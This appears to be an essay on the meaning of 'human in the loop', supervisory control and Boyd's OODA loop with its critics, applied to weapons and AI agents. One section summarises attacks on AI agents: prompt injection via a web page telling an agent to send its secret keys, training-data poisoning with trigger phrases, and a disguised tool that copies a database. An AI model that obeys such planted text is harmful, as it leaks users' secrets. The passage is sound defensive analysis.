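# People in the Loop: The OODA Loop, Its Critics, and Models of Human Agency in Automated Systems

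## What does it mean to have a person in the loop?

"Human in the loop" describes arrangements in which a machine does part of a task and a person also takes part, usually by approving, correcting or supervising what the machine does. DiNapoli (2026), in *The End of the Loop*, finds the phrase as early as 1965, in a review for NASA in which M. J. Pedelty divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. It has since moved into law and policy. A 2024 White House framework, which DiNapoli cites, barred US agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. How much protection such a rule gives depends on what "in the loop" requires.

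### Loops and supervisors

A feedback loop is a process whose results come back to it as input. In a room thermostat, a sensor measures the temperature, the device compares it with the setting, say 20 degrees, and switches the heating on if the room is colder. The room warms up, the sensor registers the change, and the heating goes off again. *The Human Side of Automation*, a primer for the US Army (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2005), explains that engineers call such a system "closed" because one can start anywhere in the diagram and follow it back to the same place.

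No person has a part in that cycle. Someone who switches a heater on when they feel cold and off when they feel warm is doing the thermostat's job. They are in the loop in the plainest sense, because without them the heating would stop responding to the room. Someone who only turns the dial to 20 is outside the fast cycle but governs it by setting the target temperature.

Turning the dial is a simple example of supervisory control, in which a person sets goals and monitors while a machine does the continuous work. According to Hawley and colleagues, the theory grew out of the engineer Thomas Sheridan's interest in space flight. Signals to a distant spacecraft take minutes or hours, so a controller on the ground cannot steer it continuously, and the spacecraft has to carry out some of the control itself. Sheridan and Hennessy (1984), in *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*,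 compare the arrangement to an office where a supervisor gives general directions and the staff work out the details and report back in summary.

Supervisory control has a strict and a loose definition. Under the strict one, the computer closes its own control loop through sensors and effectors (the parts that act on the world), and responds to new information with only blanket authorisation from the person. The loose one also includes a computer that processes data for display, or turns a command into detailed actions without checking the results. A supervisor may be unable to tell which kind of computer they are using, since everything they see and do passes through it.

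Sheridan and Hennessy break the supervisor's work into five steps: plan, instruct the computer, monitor it, intervene where necessary, and learn from the experience to plan better. Their simplest example is a lift operator who notices a passenger approaching and presses "door open" while the doors are closing. That operator is unusually well placed because the passenger is in direct view and the button works at once. Sheridan and Hennessy warn that the supervisor of a complex system cannot be aware of everything that is happening, and might not be able to take it all in even with full access to the information.

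### In, on and out

A person is usually described as being in, on or out of the loop. If the person is in the loop, the system waits for their approval before acting. If they are on the loop, the system acts unless they stop it. If they are out of the loop, the system acts and no person can step in. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) classified robotic weapons this way, and much of the later debate about them has used the same terms.

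*Constitutive vs. Corrective* (Baum and Laux, 2026) draws a sharper line between "in" and "on" the loop. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce its output without them, and on the loop if they can redirect a process that otherwise runs by itself. If a person in the loop falls asleep, the work stops and somebody notices, whereas if a person on the loop falls asleep, the work continues and may look the same from outside.

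The line between "on" and "out of" the loop is more a matter of degree. Human Rights Watch counts a weapon as fully autonomous even with a person nominally on the loop, if supervision is so limited that the person might as well be absent. Lack of time often limits supervision. Saxton (2026), in *What does "human in the loop" actually mean?*, gives the example of Phalanx, a gun that the US Navy has had at sea since 1980 to defend ships against missiles. In automatic mode it searches, tracks and fires without anyone approving each shot, because a missile skimming the sea leaves two or three seconds to react. A sailor can still switch the gun off, so the crew are on the loop over an afternoon, even though they are out of it during a single engagement.

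So the same person can be in the loop for one process and on it for another. DiNapoli gives the example of adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. The driver is in the loop for driving the car, which includes steering and deciding when to use cruise control, but on the loop for keeping speed and distance. People disagree about similar cases in the military. Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former secretary general of NATO, counts a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop, while others would say "on".

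### Three origins of one phrase

Another difficulty is that different fields put a person in the loop for different reasons. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) traces current usage to aviation, autonomous weapons and machine learning.

In aviation, the person is there to prevent harm when the automation fails. A pilot watches the autopilot and takes over if it goes wrong, so safety depends on how well the pilot can do this. Aviation also gave "out of the loop" another meaning. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a control loop, through which a person changes what a system does, from an information loop, through which a person keeps track of it. It argues that early research on "out-of-the-loop" performance was mainly about the information loop. In this sense, a pilot who is able to take the controls can still be out of the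 loop if they have lost track of what the aircraft is doing. People also use the phrase this way when they promise to keep a colleague "in the loop" without expecting the colleague to do anything.

With weapons, the person is there to authorise force. The worry is partly about error, but also about who may order a killing and who answers for it, which would matter even if the weapon never malfunctioned. Written US policy does not go as far as requiring a human in the loop, though officials often talk as though it does. DiNapoli recounts that in 2021 a US Army colonel working on defences against drones told reporters that the military lacked the authority to have a human out of the loop. The 2023 version of the Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Saxton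 points out that the directive never uses the phrase "human in the loop", and that what counts as appropriate varies with the context.

In machine learning, the phrase refers to more routine work, in which people label the examples a model learns from or check and correct its outputs. In one common method, which Baum and Laux describe, the system repeatedly selects the examples for which its predictions are least certain, and an annotator labels them. Wilson and colleagues accept that this is a loop, since the labels go back into the model and change it. But the purpose is to make the model more accurate. Once an organisation starts using the finished model, the annotator may have no connection with any decision it produces. *Human In The Loop*, a topic page from the engineering association IEEE, also uses the phrase for people who review a model after training, while it is in operation.

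These meanings are now conflated. Stanford HAI's glossary entry *What is Human-in-the-Loop?* applies the term to people who guide a system, correct its errors or make its final decisions. A company could meet that description by paying annotators, while its customers imagine someone ready to stop the system. Wilson and colleagues call this sort of thing "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing. Mitchell and colleagues find that the user of an AI agent, which carries out tasks over many steps with little human direction, now has all three roles. The user has to prevent harm and authorise consequential actions, and their clicks may then help to train the next model.

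Wilson and colleagues also object to the word "loop." A robot's controller sends out instructions and gets sensor readings back. A system that scores loan applications draws on information from many places but does not routinely send its decision back to them, so strictly there is no loop. They are right about the structure, but it changes less for the person involved than one might expect. If a loan officer has to sign off, the process must wait for that signature with or without a loop, and it still matters what the officer can know and do.

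### Twenty seconds at a console

In a hypothetical case, an air-defence system tracks an aircraft, flags it as hostile and proposes to fire a missile. An operator has 20 seconds to approve. If she does not, the system does not fire.

She is in the loop by the usual definitions. If an engineer changes the software so that the missile launches at the end of the 20 seconds unless she refuses, she is on the loop instead, though her desk, screen and clock are the same. A well-known scale of automation, which Hawley and colleagues reprint, places the two arrangements on neighbouring steps. Baum and Laux think this understates the change, because her silence used to prevent a launch and now allows one. That seems right for this example, but we can't tell from the labels whether she could recognise a mistake in either version.

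Whether she is in the loop depends on which loop is meant. She takes part in the decision to fire, but the software had already classified the aircraft as hostile before she was asked anything. Other people acted earlier still: engineers chose the criteria for "hostile", and a commander decided where to put the battery and when to turn it on. Some human control should be exercised at that stage. The US Department of Defense's directive *DoDD 3000.09* (2023) requires confidence that weapons will complete their engagements within a time and area that match what commanders and operators intended. *Principles into Practice*, a British teaching resource on military ethics, warns that "loop" can refer to anything from high-level strategy to a task in real time, and that claims about human involvement mislead unless the speaker says which.

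An operator's information matters as much as her position in the loop. Suppose her screen shows an aircraft's speed, height and heading beside the word "hostile", and all of it comes from the same radar. She can check whether the label fits the data, but not whether the data are right. A flight plan, a radio call or a second radar would give her independent evidence to compare with the label.

Time also limits what she can check. An airliner flying at 250 metres a second covers five kilometres in 20 seconds. If she needs five seconds to read the display and ten to get an answer from a neighbouring unit, she has time for only one enquiry, so she must choose it carefully. She may also have less authority than the "approve" button implies. She may need a superior's consent to refuse, or be unable to extend the deadline. Everyone on the site may know that an operator who wrongly holds fire will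 face harder questions than one who followed the system.

Wilson and colleagues end with much the same list: who is involved, where they are placed, what they can see, when they can intervene, and whether the intervention has any meaningful effect. The phrase "in the loop" covers at most part of this list. As DiNapoli objects, it sets no threshold for the quality of a person's involvement, so it applies to an operator with every advantage as well as to one with none.

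### Presence, effect and agency

The phrase runs together three things that can come apart: being present, affecting the outcome, and exercising agency.

Presence is the easiest to arrange. An operator at a console is present even if the system is in an automatic mode that she has no time to interrupt. Affecting the outcome requires more than being present. In the original version of the example, she affects every launch because the missile stays on its launcher until she presses the button. But she would still do so if she pressed "approve" each time without looking, or tossed a coin to decide. Baum and Laux conclude that a person who rubber-stamps every output is still causally in the loop but isn't providing oversight.

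Agency here means a person's capacity to form their own judgement about a decision and to change its outcome accordingly. A person can have one part of this capacity without the other. An operator may hear the pilot on the radio and be certain that the aircraft is an airliner, but be unable to act on that judgement because the console stops accepting refusals after 15 seconds. Another operator may have full power to refuse but know only that the system has labelled the aircraft "hostile", which leaves her no basis for a judgement of her own.

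To decide how independent the judgement must be, Baum and Laux ask whether the person could, in principle, have reached it by other means. A judge who consults a computed risk of reoffending can also weigh the law and the facts of the case, but a surgeon who sees tissue boundaries through a computer-generated overlay could not form the same judgement without it. The test would be too strict as a condition of agency, since nobody sees a distant aircraft without some machine's help. It seems more reasonable to require that the operator have some ground for disagreeing with the particular recommendation.

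Agency is also hard to judge from a record of what people did. An operator who studies the evidence, finds the flag correct and approves it leaves the same log entry as one who approves it without looking. They differ in what they would have done if the flag had been wrong. A low rate of overrides (rejections or replacements of what the machine proposes) therefore proves little by itself, and the cases in which the machine errs are especially informative.

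The operator's console is a decision-support system, meaning software that gathers, ranks or recommends while a person formally decides. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice when other available evidence shows that the advice is wrong. The operator would show this bias if she approved the launch after hearing the airliner's pilot on the radio.

This leaves two questions that need separate answers. The first is whether a loop, and above all the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) of US Air Force colonel John Boyd, describes human decision-making well. The second is whether real systems, with their screens, deadlines and chains of command, leave people a real say in what happens.

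## What does Boyd's OODA loop say, and how did it reach automated systems?

John Boyd (1927–1997) flew fighters in the Korean War and later influenced the design of the F-15 and F-16. From 1975 to 1995 he worked out a theory of how people win and lose conflicts. He presented it in more than 1,500 briefings but wrote little of it down. The OODA loop is the best-known part of the theory. *Snowmobiles and Grand Ideals* (Brown and Osinga, 2025) contains transcripts of the briefings with Boyd's slides and notes, which make it easier to check what he claimed.

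### A puzzle about fighter aircraft

Angerman (2004), in *Coming Full Circle with Boyd's OODA Loop Ideas*, reports that American F-86 pilots in Korea did much better than pilots of the Soviet-built MiG-15, although the MiG was in most respects the better aircraft. Boyd attributed this partly to good training and partly to the F-86's clear cockpit view, which helped pilots see the enemy first. The F-86 could also switch between manoeuvres faster than the MiG, a quality Boyd called "fast transients". Its pilot could start a turn, wait for the MiG to follow, and be turning the other way before the MiG had settled into the first turn.

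Sources disagree about when this became the OODA loop. Some historians trace it to the Korean War in the 1950s. Angerman repeats an account that dates it to 1974, when Boyd was studying the F-86's record at Nellis Air Force Base. Boyd himself wrote in the margin of a critic's paper in the early 1980s that the loop came from anomalies in the development and flight tests of the YF-16 and YF-17, two prototype fighters of the early 1970s. Brown and Osinga think this note settles the matter. It is the best evidence available, but Boyd was defending himself when he wrote it, and his knowledge of the F-86 may well have helped him notice the anomalies.

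In every version, the advantage comes from changing faster than the opponent, not flying faster. Boyd extended the idea from aircraft to people and armies. Someone in a conflict observes, makes sense of what they see, decides, acts, and repeats the cycle. Whoever completes the cycle faster leaves the opponent reacting to a situation that has passed. Suppose one pilot needs two seconds for a cycle and his opponent needs four. The slower pilot acts at four seconds on what he saw at zero, but the faster one changed course at two. This happens again on each cycle, so the slower pilot is always acting on outdated information. Boyd explained Mongol victories similarly. The Mongols fought outnumbered and widely scattered, but their intelligence, communications and mobility let them appear where defenders did not expect them.

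Boyd thought the damage would build up, and that an opponent whose actions kept failing to fit the situation would become confused and eventually unable to act. He called this folding the adversary "back inside himself", and he defended the idea with an argument from mathematics and physics. Kurt Gödel had proved that a consistent system of arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. Werner Heisenberg had shown that nobody can precisely determine both a particle's position and its momentum, and the second law of thermodynamics holds that disorder grows in a closed system. Boyd concluded that one cannot determine the character of a system from inside it, and that trying leads to confusion. An opponent without new outside information is in that position. This is at best an analogy, since none of these results is about people. Even without the analogy, someone who cannot check their beliefs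 against the world will go on acting on wrong ones.

The side with the slower loop can still win. In *Speed versus Quickness*, Chet Richards, who worked with Boyd, describes a contest in which side B has faster loops, but only side A can monitor how its opponent is making sense of events. A can then choose moves that B will misread, and so controls the pace of the contest.

### The diagram of 1995

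Brown and Osinga stress that Boyd never drew the usual picture of the loop, a circle with four words around it. But according to *Deep Dive into the OODA Loop*, he was still describing a straight sequence from observing to acting in 1989, so people had some reason to take the loop for four steps in a fixed order. Richards recalls in *Influence strategies* that Boyd sent him a pencil draft of a more complicated diagram in early 1995 and asked him to turn it into a computer graphic. They argued mostly about the arrows inside the orientation box.

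Boyd's finished diagram is dated 28 June 1995. The version in his *A Discourse on Winning and Losing* runs from left to right, starting with observation, which takes in outside information, unfolding circumstances and the effects of one's own earlier actions. An arrow marked "feed forward" carries the result to orientation, where the person makes sense of it. Boyd put five things in that box: cultural traditions, genetic heritage, previous experiences, new information, and "analyses/synthesis". Blaha, in *Interactive OODA Processes for Operational Joint Human-Machine Intelligence*, points out that people bring their heritage, culture and experience to a situation, while the new information and the analysis develop during it. By analysis and synthesis Boyd meant taking ideas apart and recombining the pieces. His stock example was a snowmobile, made by taking skis, an outboard motor, handlebars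 and rubber treads out of their usual settings and putting them together.

More feed-forward arrows lead from orientation to decision and from decision to action. Boyd labelled the decision a "hypothesis" and the action a "test", and drew feedback arrows from both to observation. Blaha explains that a person may decide to look again instead of acting. The results of an action reach later decisions only through observation and orientation, so someone who misunderstands the situation can misread the evidence that should correct them.

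Treating action as a test works well when a wrong guess does little harm. A pilot who misjudges a turn can see the result and try another. The air-defence operator with 20 seconds to approve a launch can't safely fire to find out whether the aircraft is an airliner, because a wrong guess would be disastrous. She can test the same hypothesis with a radio call and still change her mind.

Two more arrows, both labeled "implicit guidance and control", start at orientation. One goes back to observation, because what people know and expect affects what they look at. The other goes straight to action, skipping decision. A driver who sees a ball roll into the road, for example, brakes without comparing braking with swerving. Brown and Osinga describe these links as habits of response, built up over a lifetime, that in many ways "short-circuit" the loop's steps. Groups can have these habits too. Boyd's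 examples were families and sports teams, whose members work together without spelling everything out.

Boyd wanted people to use this shortcut. In his slides on command, he recommended emphasising the implicit over the explicit because doing so saves time and reduces friction. Richards, in *Boyd's Really Real OODA Loop*, takes him to mean that people should use the shortcut as much as possible against a thinking opponent. On this reading, a skilled fighter rarely goes through all four steps during a fight.

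### The missing decision step

This matters for automation because designers usually put human approval at the decision step, after the machine has gathered data, classified it and proposed an action. If Boyd was right, much expert action has no separate decision step. An experienced air-defence officer working by hand might notice an odd rate of climb, look up the civil flight schedule and hold fire without asking "engage or not?" With an approval button, she has to answer that question after the software has selected and interpreted the data, the steps where her experience would have been most useful.

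An approval step may still be worth having, partly because asking for an explicit decision can interrupt habits that are wrong. But the pause helps only if the operator has evidence and the time to weigh it.

### From doctrine to engineering

The simple version of the loop spread through the armed forces. In 1996 the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, in *Joint Vision 2010*, promised "OODA-loop dominance", meaning that American forces would "observe, orient, decide, and act much more quickly than our opponents". Brown and Osinga also find Boyd's influence in the US Marine Corps manual *Warfighting* and in *British Defence Doctrine*, both from 1997. General Tommy Franks, who commanded the invasion of Iraq in 2003, spoke of getting inside the enemy's decision cycle. In this kind of doctrine, people still carry out all four steps, and sensors and networks help them do it faster.

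Boyd complained in one slide that "command and control" stood for a top-down mentality, applied in a "rigid or mechanical (or electrical) way", which stifles people's implicit ability to deal with uncertainty. He preferred the term "appreciation and leadership".

Engineers took up the loop for a different purpose. Angerman sampled writing on it from 1976 to 2003 and found increasing use in technical contexts. He also found a divide between writers who treated the loop as a theory of competition and those who treated it as a model of information processing. The second view does not require an opponent. It makes the loop more like a list of tasks, each of which a designer can assign to a person or a computer.

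Blaha reports that some authors call the OODA loop the accepted model for command and control, but also find it too simple to build from. Rousseau and Breton responded in 2004 with a modular version that replaced Boyd's four terms with data gathering, situation understanding, action selection and action implementation. Each module had its own process, state and controls, so that programmers could build software agents to run it. In 2007 Grant, Venter and Eloff used another variant to simulate a system administrator defending a network against an intruder. Software played both the administrator and the intruder, so no step was left to a person, but the aim was to inform the design of defences, not to replace the administrator.

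*Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (Wang and Pinto, 2023) also uses the four steps to classify research on people. The survey is meant to help engineers test designs such as single-pilot airliners by computer, which requires a model of the pilot as well as the aircraft. "Observe" includes studies of how quickly and accurately people pick out a signal from noise. "Orient" includes cognitive architectures, programs that simulate human reasoning and memory. "Decide" includes satisficing, in which a person accepts an option once its payoff passes a threshold, without searching for the best one.

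"Act" includes Fitts' law, under which the difficulty of pointing at a target depends on log(D/W), where D is the distance to the target and W is its width. Doubling the distance adds a fixed amount to the difficulty, and doubling the width subtracts the same amount. The time a person needs to point at the target increases linearly with the difficulty.

Wang and Pinto leave people a substantial role, expecting them to keep supplying goals, information that automation cannot infer reliably, and decisions whose consequences it cannot predict. But their four headings have no obvious place for Boyd's arrow from orientation to action. An engineer who models a pilot's work as four steps in order can easily fit in an approval prompt, whether or not real pilots work that way.

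### A loop for the machine

Blaha goes further and gives the machine its own loop, with the same boxes and arrows as Boyd's but different contents in orientation. Chip architecture replaces genetic heritage, the operating system replaces cultural traditions, and "machine intelligence", meaning algorithms and stored knowledge, replaces previous experience. Some of these parallels are strained. An operating system determines file formats and programming languages, which is not much like how culture affects people's interpretation of events. For a system that learns, training data seem a better counterpart to both culture and experience.

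Blaha's account of how the two loops might join is more useful. In one arrangement, a person and a machine run separate loops and exchange messages, as when a drone flies into contested airspace and reports back when it can. The person still carries out all four steps, and the machine's messages are one of several sources of information. In a tighter arrangement, each observes what the other does. People who manage satellites or defend computer networks work this way because they cannot directly see what they are managing. They still orient and decide for themselves, but they observe only through the machine. Blaha recommends that such a machine show them its decisions as well as its actions. This should help them predict what it will do, but it gives them no second source of evidence about the world.

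Blaha also proposes building models of the user into the machine. A fighter jet might use such a model to predict that its pilot was about to lose consciousness from lack of oxygen. In Blaha's account, either the operator or the machine can be out of the loop. The machine might reason correctly from a wrong model of its operator, or miss a change that only the operator had understood.

### From reacting to predicting

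White (2026) argues in *Untying the OODA Loop* that the US armed forces are replacing the loop in stages, perhaps without realising how far they have gone. First, machines merge observing and orienting into "recognition". The F-35's computers, for example, combine radar, cameras and data links into a single picture on the pilot's visor, and the pilot decides and acts on it. Next, anticipation replaces recognition, with software mapping out what an enemy might do and people choosing how to prepare. In the last stage, "predict-act", the system makes a prediction, gives it a confidence score, and acts if the score passes a threshold. White's examples include the Phalanx naval gun and Ukrainian drones that steer themselves through the final part of an attack.

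At that stage the person's job is to set the conditions in advance, which White calls being "before" the loop. White wants commanders to demand near-certainty in an unclear crisis and to accept less certainty in a fast defensive fight, where waiting could be fatal. Teams should try to fool their own systems before an enemy does, and restraint should be the default response to uncertainty.

A confidence threshold gives a commander less control than it might seem to. If the threshold is 95 per cent and the confidence scores are accurate, a system acting exactly at the threshold will still be wrong one time in 20. In war the scores may well be inaccurate because, as White warns, models trained on past data fail to recognise novel events and an enemy can feed false signals to the sensors. Automated systems on opposing sides might also trigger each other. White compares this to the Flash Crash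 of 6 May 2010, when trading algorithms erased roughly a trillion dollars of market value in minutes.

White describes the change as a loop turning into a straight line. Boyd's diagram already had a line from orientation to action, so leaving out the decision is not new. The difference is that the action now depends on the machine's orientation rather than a person's. A pilot who skips the decision relies on her own experience and can change her mind mid-flight if something looks wrong. A commander who set a threshold last week relies on the machine's training, and may not learn that it no longer fits the situation until the machine has acted.

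### Agents that cannot trust what they read

Raghavan and Schneier (2025), in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, apply the loop to AI agents, which repeat it while using tools such as web search or a database. They argue that people who used the loop earlier assumed its inputs were trustworthy. An enemy could jam a fighter jet's radar or hide from it, but only within the limits of physics. An AI agent, however, reads web pages and documents that anyone could have written, including people who want to take control of it.

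One common attack is prompt injection. A language model receives instructions and other text as a single stream, with nothing to mark which words have authority. If a web page includes a sentence telling the agent to send its secret keys to a certain address, the agent may do so. An attacker can also corrupt orientation by planting text online that a developer later includes in a model's training data. Months later, the attacker can use a trigger phrase to set off the behaviour that the model learned from that text. The damage carries through to deciding and acting. For example, an agent may choose a tool that is described as submitting a database query but actually copies the database to an outsider.

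For Boyd, getting inside an opponent's loop meant acting faster than the opponent could keep up with. An attacker can get inside an AI agent's loop by directly writing what the agent observes. Speed is no defence against this, and it can increase the danger by leaving less time for checking. Raghavan and Schneier conclude that an agent can be any two of "fast", "smart" and "secure", but not all three.

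Their remedy, which they call integrity, is some way of verifying how a system interprets its data as well as the data themselves. They don't say how to build this or whether present designs allow it. They go too far when they say that reliable systems cannot rest on unreliable foundations. Hospitals achieve reliability by having fallible people check one another. But that works only if the people make different mistakes, and several copies of a model trained on the same poisoned data would tend to make the same ones.

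Raghavan and Schneier assign none of the four steps to a person. A human reviewer would most obviously be added just before the agent acts, to read its summary and approve its next step. That reviewer would depend on the same observations and training that an attacker may have corrupted, and a harmful step can look routine. To catch it, the reviewer would need evidence that had not come through the agent, just as the air-defence operator needed a second radar.

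## What is wrong with the loop as a model of deciding?

The OODA loop is a good guide for designing automated systems only if it roughly fits how people decide. If it leaves out part of that process, a designer who follows it may automate that part away without noticing, or put the person in the wrong place in the system. Psychologists have criticised the loop for omitting aspects of thinking, and soldiers have said that it also omits aspects of war. Boyd's defenders have answered most of these objections, though in some cases they concede more than they seem to.

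### Goals, and knowing where to look

The familiar circle starts with an observation. Bryant, who worked for Canada's defence research agency, objects in *Modernizing Our Cognitive Model* (2004) that this makes the decider purely reactive, because the circle has no place for goals, plans or intentions. A general who means to take a bridge by Friday has a picture of how the week should go before any news arrives, and she judges the news against it. A flooded road matters mainly if it is on her route. Bryant points to decades of studies in which people who handled complex problems well did so by identifying goals and subgoals and planning how to reach them. The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer made a similar complaint in *The Dynamic OODA Loop* (2005).

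Boyd did write about purpose. In *A Critique of The Boyd Theory*, a largely sympathetic study by a US Army major, Polk (1999) traces the whole theory to one basic aim, improving one's "capacity for independent action". Boyd also borrowed the German word *Schwerpunkt* for the focus that a commander sets so that subordinates acting on their own still work towards the same end. His diagram, however, contains no goals. None of the five things in its orientation box is a plan or an objective, so an engineer who works from the diagram has to get the goal from somewhere else. In the air-defence example, someone supplied the goal long before the operator sat down, by deciding what the battery was there to protect.

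Bryant also objects that the loop makes perception seem to work from the bottom up, with data coming in first and meaning added afterwards. He draws on the psychologist Irving Rock, who described perception as a kind of inference in which the mind works out what situation could have produced the signals it receives, and uses what it already knows to decide which signals deserve attention. For example, an air-defence operator will look for a flight plan if she knows that airliners cross her sector every morning, but without that knowledge she may never think to look, however good her radar is.

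This objection applies to the four-word circle that Bryant draws, but not to Boyd's 1995 diagram, which has an arrow from orientation back to observation for this reason. Even so, some of Boyd's admirers think "observe" is too passive. In *Evolving the OODA Loop for Strategy*, Greenwood and Hoffman replace it with "discovery" in their version for strategists, who have to search actively for what drives and constrains an adversary.

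Bryant thinks the bottom-up view has done practical harm. If deciding mainly means getting enough information, automation looks like the obvious way to improve it, and he suspects this is partly why armed forces have put so much faith in technology. Polk cites a similar argument by John Schmitt, a Marine officer, and the psychologist Gary Klein. They argue that people can combine the same battlefield facts into several different pictures, rather than fitting a fixed set together like a jigsaw, and that collecting more facts doesn't settle which picture is right. The operator's speed, height and heading readings may fit an attacking aircraft and a descending airliner equally well.

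### Which loop are the critics attacking?

The reply about perception is one case of a general defence, that critics attack an oversimplified version of the loop. In Armed Forces Journal's *Perspectives* (2011), the US Air Force officer Dave Lyle answered "Goodbye, OODA Loop", an article two retired colonels had just published. Lyle thought that the colonels and their opponents were both right, because they were talking about different loops. He agreed with the colonels that the simple circle was inadequate, but pointed out that the feedback arrows in Boyd's own diagram mean that one process need not end before the next begins, and that a person may act just to find out more. Greenwood and Hoffman defend Boyd in the same way, and Osinga's *Science, Strategy and War* (2007), the best-known study of Boyd's thought, calls the common reading incomplete.

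The defence is fair to Boyd but slightly unfair to his critics. Richards (2020) concedes in *Boyd's OODA Loop* that Boyd's briefings described the loop much as the circle shows it, so the critics were responding to what Boyd had told his audiences.

Brehmer's stronger rejoinder is that, with all the arrows in, the diagram is a stage model rather than a loop. It shows a series of processing steps in order, with several loops running among them. The simple circle supported a clear claim, that whoever gets round it faster wins, but a staff told to speed up Boyd's full diagram would first have to decide which loop to speed up. They could shorten the path from orientation to action by training together for years, or the path from action back to observation by getting damage reports sooner. The diagram doesn't help them choose between these very different projects.

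Some defenders deny that Boyd was offering a theory of deciding at all. In *Boyd's OODA "Loop": What and why?*, Richards describes the loop as an answer to a specific problem and "not, for example a model of decision making". Osinga, in his reply to the *Osinga Roundtable on Science, Strategy and War*, ranks Boyd's work among the few general theories of war, but warns that readers will struggle to find "how-to" guidelines for planning a campaign in it. Klein, whom Polk quotes, would not teach the loop as a way of making decisions, because expertise comes from experience and not from following a model.

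If they are right, psychologists have been refuting a claim that Boyd never made. But then engineers and doctrine writers who use the four steps to decide which parts of a job need a person couldn't cite him to justify it, and would have to show that the division suits the job.

### From one pilot to an army

Boyd started from air combat, where one person sees the enemy, decides and pulls the stick. Robert Bateman, a US Army captain whose argument Polk reports, objected that nobody in an army does all three. A commander seldom observes the enemy directly and relies on reports that are partial and sometimes wrong. The commander also doesn't act on the enemy directly, but gives orders to subordinates, who then start cycles of their own.

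The British officer Jim Storr, whom Richards quotes at length, supported the objection with figures. A division takes about 24 hours to carry out an operation and at least 12 to plan one, so a full loop should take at least 36 hours. Yet divisions in the Gulf War reacted far faster. Storr concluded that armies observe, orient and act continuously and make decisions only now and then. He wrote that "there is no OODA loop" and called the idea of getting inside the enemy's decision cycle "deeply flawed".

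His figures rule out a strict sequence but not overlapping cycles. A division that plans tomorrow's operation while it carries out today's can begin a new operation every 24 hours, even though each takes 36 hours from start to finish, and it can also change an operation halfway through. Richards accepts Storr's description but replies that Boyd never drew the sequence. Overlapping cycles, however, make Boyd's most famous phrase harder to understand, because a division with a dozen cycles running at once has no single cycle for the enemy to get inside.

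Storr doubted that the loop fits even fighter pilots. In a passage from *The Human Face of War*, which a reader quotes below Ed Beakley's *Boyd, Aerial Combat and the OODA Loop*, he reports that the biographies of air aces "show almost no trace of iterative behaviour in combat". He says the aces relied on an intuitive grasp of the situation and one decisive move. Beakley, drawing on his own combat experience, answers that the steps still happen, but almost at once. He argues that a trained pilot has done most of his orienting before he takes off and completes it when he sees the enemy.

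Beakley also gives a slower case in which the steps are easier to tell apart. A MiG-21 attacks an A-7, a much less agile American aircraft that is protecting a group of bombers from ground-based missiles. The A-7 pilot has to work out when to roll violently away, which direction leads to the sea, where rescuers might reach him if he ejects, and what will happen to the bombers if he leaves. That looks like observing, orienting, deciding and acting. But Beakley mentions that most pilots shot down over Vietnam never saw the aircraft that hit them. Those pilots never started the loop, so they did not lose by going through it more slowly than their opponents.

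Boyd accepted that cycles take longer at each higher level of command, since there is more to consider. His answer to this problem of scale was that senior commanders should set a slower rhythm and a common purpose, and leave their subordinates free to act quickly within them. This depends on subordinates knowing what the commander wants. Polk reports a study by Klein in which Marine Corps tactical units understood their commander's intent only half the time. Polk also cites Leonard, who expected technology to move decisions up the chain of command, because commanders at headquarters who could see the battlefield for themselves would be tempted to run the battle.

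The loop describes strategic decisions even less well. Greenwood and Hoffman, retired Marine colonels who count themselves among Boyd's supporters, cite the analyst James Hasik among those who found Boyd's cockpit experience hard to scale up. They argue that strategy is slow and collective, and that the hard part is identifying the right problem through long discussion among commanders, staffs and allies. American planners worked for 35 years on War Plan Orange, the strategy for defeating Japan. Greenwood and Hoffman also drop "act", because a high headquarters mostly passes on decisions and watches how they turn out. A defence of the loop published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, accepts that Boyd did not design it as a complete account of how to win at the strategic level.

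### Too vague to test

Bryant calls the loop "too vague" because it names four activities without specifying how anyone performs them or what information a commander needs. Richards finds it odd that Boyd never defined the loop, since Boyd loved formal definitions and put at least 24 of them into one section of a single briefing. Boyd also never defined "operating inside" an opponent's loop. He came closest on the 132nd chart of *Patterns of Conflict*, where he suggested going through the four steps "more inconspicuously, more quickly, and with more irregularity". These aims can conflict. For example, a column that moves only at night to stay hidden will arrive later than one that takes the main road by day.

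Richards tries to fill the gap by pointing to the result. He writes that a side that causes confusion, panic and paralysis in its opponent is operating inside the opponent's loop, however anyone draws it. This makes the theory impossible to refute, because an army that moved faster than its enemy and still lost would, by definition, never have been inside the enemy's loop. Beakley's reply to Storr has the same weakness, since he holds that it does not matter if the steps happen too quickly for anyone to observe.

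In *The Use and Misuse of the OODA Loop*, Rao compares Boyd's diagram with Freud's division of the mind into id, ego and superego. He sees both as prescient attempts to describe cognition that people codified and popularised before there was enough evidence to support them. That seems about right. A model too imprecise to test can still help people notice things, but it can't serve as evidence that one design is better than another.

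Historical cases have not settled the matter either. Huba Wass de Czege, the colonel assigned to write the US Army's main operations manual in the 1980s, complained that Boyd's followers assumed armies fall apart easily when surprised. He pointed to the German invasion of the Soviet Union, where the defenders suffered enormous shocks and kept fighting. Another officer, Daniel Bolger, argued that the quick German and Israeli victories Boyd's followers liked to cite were due to the poor quality of the losing side. Polk, who reports both arguments, defends Boyd against much of Bolger's criticism but leaves this point open. A handful of famous campaigns probably can't resolve it, since the faster army was often also better trained and better led.

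Polk reports only one testable claim, which he treats as unverified. Klein had heard of Soviet studies that reportedly suggested that units that halve their decision time may consistently defeat opponents five times as large. This would be surprising, because deciding often takes only a small part of an operation's time.

### Four delays

Brehmer's most useful objection concerns where the rest of the time goes. Boyd's diagram has arrows coming in from the environment but no box for the environment itself, so it has nowhere to put what happens between an action and its result. The diagram does show results coming back as feedback, as Boyd's defenders can point out, but it doesn't show how long that takes.

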